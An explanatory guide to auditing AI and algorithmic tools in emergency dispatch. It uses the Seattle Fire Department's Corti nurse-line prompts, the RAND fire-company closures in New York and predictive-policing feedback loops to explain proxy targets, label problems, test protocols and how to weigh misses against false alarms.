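# Auditing and validating AI systems used in emergency services and other public safety decisions

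## What are these systems, and what does it mean to audit one?

Ambulance, fire and police services use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with tasks such as answering calls, judging how urgent they are, choosing which crews to send and deciding where crews should wait for the next call. Some tools only transcribe what a caller says. Others influence whether an ambulance is sent at all, and these need the closest checking because people in an emergency cannot take their call elsewhere and may not know that software is involved. An audit is a documented examination of a system against stated criteria, ending in findings that someone must respond to. The right criteria depend on how the software affects the handling of a call.

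### An emergency call from answer to outcome

A caller first reaches an emergency call centre, known to Americans as a 911 center and in US law as a public safety answering point. A call-taker asks scripted questions to establish where the caller is and what has happened, then gives the call a type and a priority. A dispatcher chooses which crew to send, though in some centres one person does both jobs. The crew treats the patient, puts out the fire or finds that no help is needed. The call recording is filed, and a supervisor may review it later.

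Many emergency call centres introduce AI at call intake, on their non-emergency lines. In March 2025, CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, reported that an AI assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, was handling up to 40% of calls on administrative lines, and that an AI call-taker named Matthew was doing similar work in Charleston County, South Carolina. New Orleans tried AI triage on 911 calls, starting with those about vehicle accidents, according to NTIA, the telecommunications arm of the US Commerce Department.

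Once a person is on the line, software can transcribe and translate the conversation as it happens. Nashville's centre has used live transcription since June 2024. CISA says live translation in New Orleans and elsewhere lets staff process calls 70% faster because they no longer need an outside interpreter, but the agency gives no method for the figure. Later steps may depend on the transcript. If the software gets a word wrong, any alert that relies on that word will be wrong too.

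The next step is classification, which means deciding what kind of emergency this is. A simple tool searches the transcript for keywords and alerts a supervisor when it finds them, as Hamilton County, Tennessee, does for critical incidents. A more advanced tool estimates from the conversation whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The Danish company Corti makes such a model, which researchers in Denmark have tested in trials.

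The classification helps determine the case's priority. Setting the priority too low, called undertriage, can lead to the caller's death. Overtriage, or setting it too high, can also be fatal because it ties up a crew that the next caller needs. European Union law treats AI that sets such priorities as high-risk.

Software also helps with dispatch, and much of it is older and simpler than what people now mean by AI. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022), prepared for Seattle's city auditor, examined the Seattle Fire Department's dispatch software, which recommends types of unit to send based on the reported problem and the location. Before anyone calls, other models forecast how many calls each district will produce in the coming hours, propose where ambulances should wait, rank buildings for fire inspection, or estimate where crime is likely. Gunshot detectors and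 wildfire sensors can raise an alert without a caller. After a call, software can check the recording to see whether the call-taker asked the right questions and followed the centre's procedures.

In early December 2026, Carey (2026) reported in *Survey*, written for a fire-service news site, that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The survey polled 740 individual emergency communications professionals, so a large center may have been counted more than once. The 42% also includes both centers that use AI on live calls and centers that are still deciding whether to buy it. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human staff.

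Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes an earlier survey in which 42% of centres were not using AI but were interested in it, a different measure from the previous 42%. Among centres that had adopted AI, one in four used it for live transcription and 19% for translation. Another 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants, which were the least common uses at the time and the ones with the most influence over what happens to a caller.

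### Predictive models and allocation models

Two kinds of model are used in all these steps, and they need different tests. A predictive model estimates something unknown, such as whether a caller is in cardiac arrest or where fires are likely. An allocation model assigns limited crews, vehicles or inspections, or recommends where they should go.

An auditor can test a prediction, such as whether a patient is in cardiac arrest, against the record once the outcome is known. To test an allocation, the auditor must also know what the service wanted and what would have happened under some other plan. Suppose an allocation model uses a perfect forecast of tonight's calls to station every ambulance downtown, where most of the calls will be. The average response time falls, but a person having a stroke at the edge of the county waits forty minutes. Whether that is a good plan depends on how much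 the service cares about the average caller and how much about the callers who are hardest to reach.

Products often combine prediction and allocation. A pop-up message that suggests sending a caller to a nurse contains a prediction that the caller is not in danger and a recommendation to keep the ambulance for someone else. The prediction can be sound even if the allocation is poor, for instance because the nurse cannot quickly get an ambulance for a caller who turns out to need one.

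### What an audit has to establish

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification is evidence that a system was built to its specification, while validation is evidence that it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. If the specification calls for an alert whenever a caller reports chest pain, an engineer can verify the software by playing it a few hundred recordings and counting the alerts. This test would not show whether the alerts get patients treated sooner during a busy, understaffed night shift. A system can meet its specification and still fail validation if the specification is wrong.

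An impact assessment is an analysis, usually done before a system goes live, of how the system could affect people and how to reduce the harm. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes Seattle's version as an analysis of how a project gathers, processes and uses personal data. The department that wants the technology fills in the answers itself, so the assessment is a useful record of intentions, which an audit has to compare with what happened.

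Who conducts the audit also matters. The provider is the organisation that develops or supplies a system, and the deployer is the one that uses it. In a first-party audit, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the deployer examines it as a customer, and in a third-party audit, a body independent of both does.

For predictive models, most audits will lean on four measures. Take a model that flags calls as cardiac arrests:

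- Sensitivity is the share of real cardiac arrests that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of all other calls that the model leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged calls that turn out to be real cardiac arrests.
- Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, so that events to which the model gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

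A model can do well on some of these measures and poorly on others. At a hypothetical centre that takes 100,000 calls, 1,000 of them cardiac arrests, a model with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97% flags 850 of the arrests and misses 150. It also flags 3% of the other 99,000 calls, which is 2,970. Its positive predictive value is 850 / (850 + 2,970), or about 22%, so more than three in four flags are false alarms despite the high specificity. At a centre where cardiac arrests are half as common, the positive predictive value would drop to about 12% even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, so a value measured in one city may not hold in another.

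### The Seattle case

The Seattle Fire Department has used Corti's AI on live 911 medical calls since December 2023. The public learned this from a newspaper in June 2026. Most of what follows comes from Daniel Beekman's reporting for The Seattle Times, beginning with *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

The department began working with Corti before it used the AI on live calls. In 2019 they signed a data-sharing agreement that gave Corti recordings of 911 calls, which it needed to train its software. Around then the department also rebuilt its call-taking process on custom Corti software. The department says it used the AI at first only for quality assurance on completed calls, because its staff could review just a small percentage of them. Corti has claimed more in its marketing. Its chief executive has written that AI has given "real-time, data-driven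 support" in cities like Seattle since 2019.

The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) describes a 2019 memo in which a city technology officer warned the fire department that experimenting with AI on medical calls would pose equity risks. The officer knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias by race and gender, and recommended mitigation, including a plan to share details with the public. Very little seems to have come of the warning. The memo also raised concerns about accents and disabilities, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). These concerns were reasonable because software that processes speech does not work equally well for different people, as the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 points out.

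In 2022 the Seattle Fire Department began transferring some 911 patients to a nurse line in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR). The nurses can give advice, connect a patient to virtual care, send a car to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance. The transfers were meant to relieve a stretched system of minor cases. According to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, the department also changed AMR's contract that year. AMR normally faces penalties when ambulances it sends to 911 callers miss the city's time standards. Under the new terms, ambulances ordered by a nurse were exempt from both the standards and the tracking.

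Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022, was sent to the nurse line, called back several times and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit against the city and AMR, which AMR settled in the summer of 2026. Many people have heard of the nurse line because of her death. The AI could not have contributed to it, because the live prompts began in December 2023, but OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists a wrongful death lawsuit among the things the AI contributed to. Her case is still relevant because the prompts now steer people to the nurse line, where the exemption from time standards still applies.

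Corti's software analyses every 911 medical call and shows the dispatcher an on-screen prompt when it classifies a call as suitable for the nurse line. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, has said that the prompt depends on the caller's words, pace and tone. The dispatcher can follow the prompt or ignore it, and the department says it does not penalise anyone for ignoring it.

The consequence of a false positive depends on what the system is looking for. When a cardiac arrest model raises a false alarm, an ambulance goes to somebody who did not need it. For the nurse-line prompts, a "positive" is a call that can safely do without an immediate ambulance, so a false positive steers a sick person away from one. This error is called undertriage, and an auditor would want to know its rate first.

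Nobody has published that rate. The public figures measure volume. In a 2024 news release from Corti, the fire department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in 911 calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected this to 32%, and a Corti spokesperson added that the increase was in line with the department's protocols. It is hard to judge quality from even the corrected figure, because the software could produce the same increase by finding suitable callers whom dispatchers had been missing or by nudging dispatchers to divert people who should have had an ambulance. Showing that the prompts caused the increase would also require some comparison with calls that had none.

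Dispatchers had been using the nurse line at different rates, and Sayre hoped the prompts would even this out. In 2025 he told a symposium that they had not. At the same event he said that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. This is hard to accept in the sense of validation given earlier, because the department's one stated aim with a known result had failed, and a year later it still had no metrics to share on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers. The department also could not give a detailed accounting of what it pays Corti, beyond a total of about $260,000 a year.

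The 2022 contract change makes the gap harder to close. Counting the callers whom a prompt wrongly diverted requires following diverted callers to see what happened to them, including how long they waited if the nurse decided they needed an ambulance after all. The city stopped tracking those waits before it began using the AI. AMR may have the records, but the city has been running the prompts without looking at those records.

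A public review under Seattle's surveillance ordinance might have caught this. The ordinance requires review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The City Auditor's 2022 review covered the department's ordinary dispatch software, but Corti's AI, which analyses callers' voices, was never assessed under the ordinance. The department did not notify callers about the AI, either during calls or on its website. The Urbanist, a local news site, listed Corti among the city's 18 completed AI pilots, but described it as a test involving audio analysis of non-emergency calls, although the software was prompting dispatchers on 911 calls.

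The department and the company have both replied, mainly to say that dispatchers make the decisions. Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, called the department's approach conservative and said that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" over each call. Corti said that it supports trained dispatchers who follow the department's protocols and does not replace or override clinical judgement. On privacy, Lombard said that patients' confidential information is not at risk, and Corti said that it does not own the Seattle data and may not use it to train models for other customers.

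These answers address control and privacy, but not whether the prompts improve decisions. Dispatchers can have final authority and still be strongly influenced by the prompts. If the prompts drove the increase in diversions, as Sayre said, they changed what dispatchers did on many calls. The prompts may well have benefits. The chief has said that call volume is rising quickly and the department has a limited number of units, and keeping an ambulance free matters a lot to the next person whose heart stops. But whether the prompts provide that benefit is also a question about outcomes, and answering it requires the same missing data.

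In June Lombard promised openness from then on, and gave a plan for AI note-taking by crews as an example. The August 2026 impact assessment came out of that plan. It covers Corti Assistant, a phone and tablet app that transcribes what ambulance crews and patients say to each other at the scene. It does not cover the 911 prompts, which still lack a review. Crew members correct the app's transcript, a language model extracts the medically relevant details, and the crew checks these before pasting them into the patient's record. The Seattle Fire Department committed its crews to telling patients about the app where applicable, and to leaving it off if they object. People who call 911 have been given neither notice nor a choice about the software used on their calls, which has far more effect on what happens to them.

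In September 2026, Bob Kettle, who chairs the City Council's public safety committee, called in fire officials to discuss the matter. Scoggins repeated that the decision rests with the dispatcher. He said AMR was responsible for tracking the untracked waits, because low-level calls "are now out of our system". Kettle replied that residents want to know whether help is coming and when. He said afterwards that the city should track the waits and consider time standards for them, as some other cities with nurse lines do. That would need the agreement of AMR, which signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Scoggins said the department had not asked the company but could. Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington is evaluating the AI program's effectiveness, but did not immediately give details.

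After the 2019 memo became public in early November, experts called on the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation was complete. As of early December, there was no public sign of a suspension, new terms with AMR, or results from the university.

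## Is the system aiming at the right goal, and is its data sound?

Before an auditor can measure how well a system works, someone has to say what it is for. A predictive model has a target variable, the recorded quantity it is trained to estimate. An allocation model has an objective function, a formula that scores each possible plan so that the software can pick the best one. Both are usually stand-ins for what the service cares about, because response times, arrests and bills are easier to record than survival, danger and need. An audit should start with the stand-in because every later test depends on it, and a model can estimate its target accurately even if the target is wrong.

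### How a stand-in departs from the aim

Ambulance and fire services often use response time as a proxy for survival. A minute's delay matters far more to someone whose heart has stopped than to someone with a sprained wrist, but a model that minimises average response time weights both equally. Police software uses recorded crime as a proxy for crime. The records depend on where officers patrol and who reports, so, as Lum and Isaac (2016) put it in *To predict and serve?*, such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

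Where they exist, the crew's findings or the hospital's diagnosis are a better target for a triage model than past dispatch codes. Dispatch codes are tempting to use because every old call already has one, but they only record what a call-taker thought after a minute or two of questions. If call-takers tended to underrate strokes in people who sounded drunk, a model trained on their codes would do the same, and a test against those codes would count each mistake as a correct answer.

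Health care offers a well-documented case of a wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help was for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted what each patient's care would cost. The researchers could compare the scores with both costs and illness because they had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

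The software looked fair on costs but not on illness. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. But at the score that selected patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending understated their needs. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but that did not prevent the problem. The researchers estimated that closing the gap would have raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

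The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at forecasting spending, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, their measure of the bias fell by 84%.

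Doctors had a say in who entered the programme, but this helped very little. The group they enrolled was 19.2% Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that random selection within each band of scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Giving a person the final decision, as Seattle does with its dispatchers, may not make up for a badly chosen target.

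### The New York fire models

Fire services ran into the same problem half a century ago. In 1968 New York City partnered with the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for military work, to study the city's problems. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, describe the work from the modellers' side, as Kolesar was one of them. Fire alarms had almost doubled in five years, from 116,000 to 227,000, with almost no increase in firefighting resources. Some companies (crews with their engine or ladder truck) went out more than 8,000 times a year.

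The fire department wanted to save lives and property, and the team knowingly used response time as a proxy for both. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discussed using "internal" measures of performance as proxies for "global" ones. Thomson (2012), writing in the magazine Fire Engineering, quotes a 1975 article in which the modellers presumed that shorter response times would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

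Much of the work rested on a simple rule, the square root law. Distance grows with the square root of area, so the average travel time in a district is roughly

T = k × √(A / (C − U))

where A is the district's area, C is the number of companies stationed there, U is the number that are busy, and k is a constant that depends on speed. Take two districts of the same size, one with 16 free companies and the other with 4. Closing one company adds about 3% to the average travel time in the first district and about 15% in the second. By this measure, closures do the least harm where companies are closest together. In New York that was where buildings were crowded and fires frequent, because the department had put its companies where the fires were.

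Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, describe how the models turned this rule into closures. Both are urban epidemiologists and opponents of the project, which they have criticised since the 1970s. By their account, analysts sorted the city into seven hazard classes and compared response times within each class. An area with faster responses than others in its class could lose a company. From 1975, a second model calculated the effect of each possible closure and selected the one that left the lowest average travel time.

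The Wallaces object to what the models assumed about travel and workload:

- Early versions assumed that fire trucks moved at 20 miles per hour. The team later timed about 2,000 runs by 15 units, but 11 of the units were in Lower Manhattan and none was an engine.
- The models assumed that each alarm drew two engines and two ladder trucks. Until late 1974 the standard was three engines and two ladders.
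- The clock stopped at the alarm box. Getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a family house.

The assumption about how many units responded to each alarm matters most, because a model that undercounts busy fire companies will wrongly show spare capacity in the districts with the most fires.

Green and Kolesar say that the team measured speeds across the city despite resistance from the firefighters' union, and that its travel-time formula later held up in other cities. They also describe a workload error in the institute's model for police patrol cars. The model did not account for calls that drew more than one car, which made up more than 30% of New York's police calls, and it significantly underestimated delays once the force had shrunk in the late 1970s.

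RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) states that the team had validated the travel-time model in New York. The Wallaces reply that the team only compared its models with its own simulation. Even a perfect forecast of travel times could not have shown that the times were a good guide to deaths and damage. According to the Wallaces, Edward Ignall, one of the modellers, raised this problem in a memo around 1972. He asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed using the department's fire records to find out how damage grew with distance, but the closures went ahead without an answer.

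Ignall and colleagues (1975) report in *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* that the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others in November 1972. In the areas with the most fires, it also began sending fewer companies in the first response to alarms that seemed less serious. More closures followed as the city ran out of money. Green and Kolesar count 24 closed company locations by 1978, with 10 of the companies permanently disbanded. Thomson cites the Wallaces' figure of 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. The Wallaces say that most of the losses were in poor minority neighbourhoods such as Brownsville and the South Bronx. Residents and the union sued and lost, partly because the analysis supporting the closures was so strong.

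The Wallaces argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of building fires and fed a related epidemic of abandonment. Penguin Random House, which publishes Joe Flood's book *The Fires*, goes further and blames fires that displaced more than 600,000 people on the withdrawal of fire protection based on RAND's models.

The modellers answer that the mayor's office had demanded cuts, that they looked for the least harmful ones, and that other considerations, some openly political, also shaped the list. In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, Chaiken and colleagues (1980) complained that the Wallaces had replied to a paper that barely mentioned New York by repeating old allegations. Wolfe, in a rebuttal of Flood's book, calls the book's thesis unsupportable.

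In a newer history, *Born in Flames*, the historian Bench Ansfield instead blames landlords, arguing that they set the most destructive fires to collect insurance, according to Temple University (2025). *The Burning of the Bronx*, published in Metropolitics, describes a landlord who bought a building for $5,000 and hired a handyman to burn it; the building was insured for more than 50 times that price. The Wallaces maintain that proven arson was never more than a small proportion of building fires. Ansfield dates the wave of fires from 1968, four years before the first closures, so the closures cannot have started it. They could still have made it worse, because any fire does more damage when help comes late, but how much worse is still in dispute.

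There is a case against the target whichever side of that dispute is right. Thomson points out that response times were short in the high-loss areas because the department had stationed more companies there, so a rule that takes companies from places with short response times takes them from places with many fires. New York closed six companies in 2003 and proposed closing 20 more in 2011, again relying partly on response times. Thomson found that 21 of those 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

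### Where the records come from

A service can choose a sensible target and still train its model on inaccurate records of it. Developers call the recorded answer for each past case its label. An auditor should find out who wrote each label, when, and what they could see at the time. A crew might record that a patient was "not seriously ill" after a full examination or after a glance through a doorway.

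Some emergencies never enter the records because nobody calls. Lum and Isaac note that people's willingness to report crime varies with their trust in the police, so reporting rates differ between neighbourhoods. Other people call but fail to get through. In the 1970s New York replaced its pull-lever fire alarms with boxes that connected the caller to a dispatcher. The Wallaces say that many people left before the dispatcher spoke, and that the department sent only one engine to these silent alarms. An auditor can look for emergencies missing from the records by comparing calls from each district with hospital arrivals, death records or surveys.

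Other cases enter the records without an outcome. A service learns how sick a caller was only if it sends a crew to examine them. This is the selective labels problem, and Seattle's untracked nurse-line waits are an example. Suppose a centre rates 1,000 calls as minor, sends crews to 700 of them and diverts the other 300. The crews find 14 seriously ill patients. The centre underrated between 1.4% of the calls, if none of the diverted callers was seriously ill, and 31.4%, if all of them were. The truth is surely nearer the low end, but the centre cannot tell how near from its own records. Someone has to follow up the diverted callers, or a random sample of them, through hospital and death records.

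The emergency response can also distort an outcome. If crews reach a certain kind of patient quickly and save nearly all of them, a model trained on deaths may rate such patients as low-risk and recommend a slower response. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a version of this problem and ran checks to rule out a large effect on their health measures from the extra help some patients received.

Leakage is training a model on information that would not be available when it makes its estimate. Dispatch records are prone to it because staff update them as an incident unfolds. The final incident type may reflect what the crew found, and the number of units sent reflects how serious the incident turned out to be. A model trained on these fields will do very well on old calls and badly on live ones. Rebuilding each record as it stood at the moment of the decision prevents this, but requires a time stamp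 for every field. Duplicate calls cause a related problem. If ten people report the same crash and their calls are split between the training and test data, the model is tested on an incident it was trained on.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a model's past decisions shape the data it later learns from. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police used to patrol district A more heavily, so they recorded 60 crimes in A and 40 in B.

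1. The software compares the records and sends the day's only patrol to A.
2. The patrol finds one crime, as it would have in B. The count for A rises to 61, and B stays at 40 because nobody was there to look.
3. The next day the software uses the new counts and sends the patrol to A again.

After 100 days the counts are 160 and 40, so A's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%, although the districts are still identical. An auditor who checked the software against the records would find it right every day.

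Lum and Isaac tested this idea with police records from Oakland, California. They chose drug offences because they could estimate drug use without police data, by combining a national survey with a simulated population of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times more common in neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard than elsewhere. They then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of crime-prediction software, for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the police records.

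That first test assumed that extra patrols would not uncover extra crime. In a second test, the researchers raised the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, then fed the results back into the algorithm. Its forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the places it had already targeted. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how a feedback loop could work, but not how strong it is in any real city.

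PredPol responded, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the study used drug crime because an independent survey existed, and that the feedback loop does not depend on the survey being right. The Markup (2021) noted that the study was also limited because it did not use predictions PredPol had given to a police force. Few independent reviews of such software exist, because the companies have not released their raw data.

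In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model one officer and two districts. Each day the officer goes to a district with a probability equal to its share of recorded crime. They assume, generously, that the officer finds crime at its true rate. If the districts have the same true crime rate, each district's long-run share of recorded crime is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting records. If district A starts with 60 recorded crimes and district B with 40, A's share would average 60% indefinitely, so the original error would persist. If the true rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the district with the higher rate.

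Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records no matter where officers are sent. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. They also found a correction that worked in simulation. If police go to A 90% of the time, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B, so the two districts contribute equally to its data when their crime rates are equal. They warn that this correction may fail if reporting is uneven, as it often is.

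By the same reasoning, the danger should be greatest where staff find cases by looking for them, as in proactive patrols and fire inspections. Inspectors can only record violations in buildings they visit. The danger is smaller for a model that forecasts ambulance demand, because most of its data comes from people who call for help regardless of where ambulances are stationed.

### Documents an auditor should demand

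An auditor should have these documents before testing accuracy:

- A statement from the service of what the system is for, which target or objective function it uses, and which alternatives the service rejected and why.
- Evidence that the stand-in tracks the real aim locally, such as a study of how survival or fire damage changes with each minute of delay.
- The weights and settings that trade one group of callers against another, with the name of the person who approved them. Kenneth Rider, one of the New York modellers, built a model with an explicit setting that balanced the citywide average travel time against equal times between regions.
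- A list of assumptions about speed, workload and the number of units sent to each call, with the date and place of the measurements behind them.
- A description of every data field that covers who fills it in, when, and whether anyone can change it later.
- A count of the cases that the developers excluded and of those with no known outcome, with the results of any follow-up.
- A log of what the system recommended and what staff did, which marks whether each case came from a member of the public or from staff whom the system had sent.

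## How accurate is it on local cases, and how much accuracy is enough?

With those documents, an auditor can measure how often the system is right. The provider may already have an accuracy figure, but only for the cases it tested and the settings it chose. The service needs a figure for its own calls, and should decide before the test what figure would be good enough.

### The test protocol

The auditor, the provider and the service should agree on the test in writing before anyone sees a result:

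1. The provider locks one version of the model, with all its settings. If an update arrives halfway through, the results describe neither version.
2. The test calls come from a later period than the training data. Otherwise the test cannot reveal drift, a change in cases, data or practice that makes a model less accurate over time.
3. The calls come from the service's own area and include every call in the period, even those to which nobody sent a crew.
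4. Clinicians choose the reference standard, meaning the record or judgement that counts as the right answer for each call.
5. The service fixes the threshold, the score at which the software raises an alert. An analyst who tries twenty thresholds and reports the best one will overstate how well the model works.
6. The service sets a pass mark, based on how well its staff do now without the model.
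7. The auditor breaks down the results by call type, hour and language, and gives the number of cases behind each figure.

External validation means testing a model on data from a new place or period. A good way to collect this data is to run the model in shadow mode, where it processes live calls but nobody sees its output. If staff could see its alerts, they might act differently, which would change the records used in the test.

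In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) wanted to re-examine ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had done badly in a triage test earlier that year. The tested version had not been locked and was no longer available, and its instructions and safeguards were secret, so they had to study the model reportedly behind it instead.

The rule about including every call matters because selecting cases can greatly change the measured accuracy. In the cardiac arrest studies covered by *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, specificity ranged from 32.3% to 99.6%, and none of the studies used unselected calls.

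### What counts as the right answer

Of these choices, the reference standard is probably the hardest to agree on. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) examined 96,099 ambulance dispatches in the region around Quebec City. Call-takers assigned priorities using a widely used script, without AI, and the researchers compared those priorities with what paramedics found at the scene. Call-takers rated 79% of the cases urgent, but paramedics judged 80% of the patients stable. About three in four urgent dispatches therefore counted as overtriage.

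The script's owners rejected that conclusion. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, argue that a 50-year-old with chest pain needs a prompt examination whatever it finds, so finding the patient stable does not prove that the priority was wrong. They also object that the researchers treated three priority levels as equally urgent. That grouping explains only part of the result, because overtriage was still 66% when the researchers left out the least urgent level.

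The point about chest pain is fair, and an auditor can address it with two standards. The patient's condition or diagnosis is the better standard for undertriage, because a caller who turned out to be dying needed help fast, however mild the call sounded. For overtriage, clinicians who don't know the outcome or the model's output can listen to the recording and decide what priority the call deserved on the information available.

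The parties also have to agree on the denominator for the undertriage rate. In the Quebec data, call-takers gave a low priority to 19 patients with allergic reactions whom paramedics found to need urgent care. That is 18% of the 107 allergy calls given a low priority, but 5% of the 403 allergy patients who needed urgent care. A supplier could truthfully quote either figure. Definitions of undertriage also vary between studies of AI. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, another systematic review, reports rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the study with the lowest rate may have counted only errors that could cause harm.

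### Weighing misses against false alarms

In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, only 22% of the model's alerts were right. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how well call-takers do without it. In *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of English emergency calls, call handlers recognised 134 of 184 arrests, a sensitivity of 72.8%, with a specificity of 99.4%. Applying those rates to the same 100,000 calls gives a rough comparison:

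| | Arrests found | Arrests missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call handlers, at the English rates | 728 | 272 | 594 | 55% |
| Example model | 850 | 150 | 2,970 | 22% |

The model finds 122 more cardiac arrests than the call handlers and raises 2,376 more false alarms, which is between 19 and 20 for each extra arrest found. By these figures, it is better than the call handlers only if missing an arrest is at least 20 times as bad as sending a crew on a false alarm. In practice, the model would advise call handlers rather than replace them. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested that arrangement in a randomised trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

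With a life at stake, twenty to one is an easy choice on a quiet night, when a false alarm uses little more than fuel and a crew's time. But if the 100,000 calls are a year's worth, the model adds six or seven false alarms a day, and some may come when every other ambulance is busy.

A service that settles on a ratio can turn it into a threshold. If C_miss is the cost of a missed emergency and C_false is the cost of a false alarm, the software should raise an alert whenever the probability of an emergency is above

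C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for an alert is a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. By the same calculation, software that prompts call-takers to divert callers, as in Seattle, should suggest the nurse line only when the chance of an emergency is below 9%. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, that limit falls to about 1%.

The software's decisions imply a ratio even if nobody chose one. Yamin and colleagues used the formula in reverse to find the ratios implied by language models' recommendations. They gave 18 model configurations written descriptions of patients and asked, in separate queries, how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. A model that recommends hospital whenever it estimates the risk at above 10% is treating a missed emergency as nine times as bad as a needless visit. The implied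 ratios varied a lot between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of the clear emergencies in these cases and raised false alarms on about 10% of the others. The model reportedly behind it was good at distinguishing emergencies from non-emergencies. All the models that Yamin and colleagues compared in their main analysis had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95 to 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so random guessing would score 0.5. Telling the model that a miss was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Much of the danger therefore seems to have come from an unstated preference about how to weigh misses against needless referrals.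 Some of it had another source, because the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probabilities should have allowed at the same rate of false alarms.

Choosing the ratio means deciding which callers will bear more risk, so the provider should not make that choice. The service's medical director is well placed to propose a ratio, and the council, board or ministry responsible for the service should approve and publish it. Quebec comes close to this arrangement. In its scripted system, a provincial committee of experts sets the priority for each dispatch code. In June 2023 the committee raised the priority of 102 codes and lowered that of 24. Nicoletta and colleagues found that undertriage fell from 5.5% in 2022 to 4.7% in 2023, while overtriage rose from 75.1% to 77.7%. People who disagree with the committee's choice know who made it and roughly how it affected both error rates.

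### How many cases a rare failure needs

Suppose a model catches all 300 cardiac arrests in a test. A model with a true miss rate of 1% would do this about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the test shows, at 95% confidence, only that the true miss rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a model misses none of n cases, the upper limit on its true miss rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 arrests without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the upper limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

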